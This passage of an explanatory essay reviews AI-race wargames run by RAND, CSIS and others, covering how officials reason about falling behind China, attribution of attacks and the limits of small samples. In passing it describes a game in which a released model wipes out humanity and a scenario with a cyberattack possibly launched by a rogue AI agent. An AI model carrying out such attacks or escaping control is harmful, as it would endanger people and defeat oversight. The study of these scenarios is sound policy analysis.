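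TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 people, among them former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, an open trade measure that the moderator said had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The scenario ended in 2027, when one team released a model without knowing whether it was safe and the model wiped out humanity. TIME points out that the rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Those assumptions make it hard for players to reach an uneventful outcome.

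Even so, the games offer some evidence about how people reason when they fall behind. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers say they have grown more concerned about military action by governments that see themselves losing. The players acted on the belief that the leader's AI might be decisive, without needing proof that it would be.

### What officials recommended in the Day After exercises

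RAND's Day After AGI exercises focus more narrowly on how the US government would respond to a single shock. Participants play the senior officials who advise the President. In a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor, they consider options and recommend a course of action over two turns. Nobody plays China, so the exercises can show what Americans would propose but not how Beijing would answer.

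Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

Participants who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, and recognized that this would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures. That belief also determined how seriously participants took options that might help the United States but endanger stability with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of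 America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

The exercise therefore supports Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs drive the danger. It also resembles Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a government's choice depends on whether it thinks the prize or the shared danger is larger. But participants given the same briefing disagreed with each other. A real administration would have the same argument, and its decision might depend on which officials were in office.

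Time pressure made the disagreement worse. Participants had to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. A state that cannot verify whether a company in its own country has built AGI will have far more trouble verifying whether a laboratory abroad has.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Robot Insurgency, the second scenario in the series, covers four runs with different participants. The scenario begins with a massive cyberattack that the US government is struggling to attribute. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. This weakens the hope that ambiguity will keep a covert contest calm. The same attack could lead to a diplomatic protest, a police investigation or retaliation against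 Beijing, and officials would have to choose before they knew which was right.

Six runs and four runs are enough to uncover an argument that officials might have, but too few to show how often it would end badly. Even if none of six independent games had led to war, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 39 percent. The published accounts also cover only a small part of the work. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page says that its center has run hundreds of simulations. The White House has also held its own. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, told TIME that officials began meeting in 2022 to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race, but the details remain classified.

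More runs of these games would help only if the organizers changed one thing at a time. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes teaching and exploratory games from analytic ones, whose designers control the variables, run the game at scale and use it to test a specific hypothesis. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and the Day After exercises are mainly for exploring policy.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 as a randomized trial, in which players faced rivals with different levels of AI. The rival's level had no observable effect on their strategy. This is some reason to doubt that news of a rival's progress alone would push a government to attack. But the games treated AI as one more influence on military power, and few people in early 2023 expected superintelligence within a few years. A fair test of restraint would use the same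 design but vary how close the rival was to a decisive system, and let players choose among sabotage, open attack and waiting.
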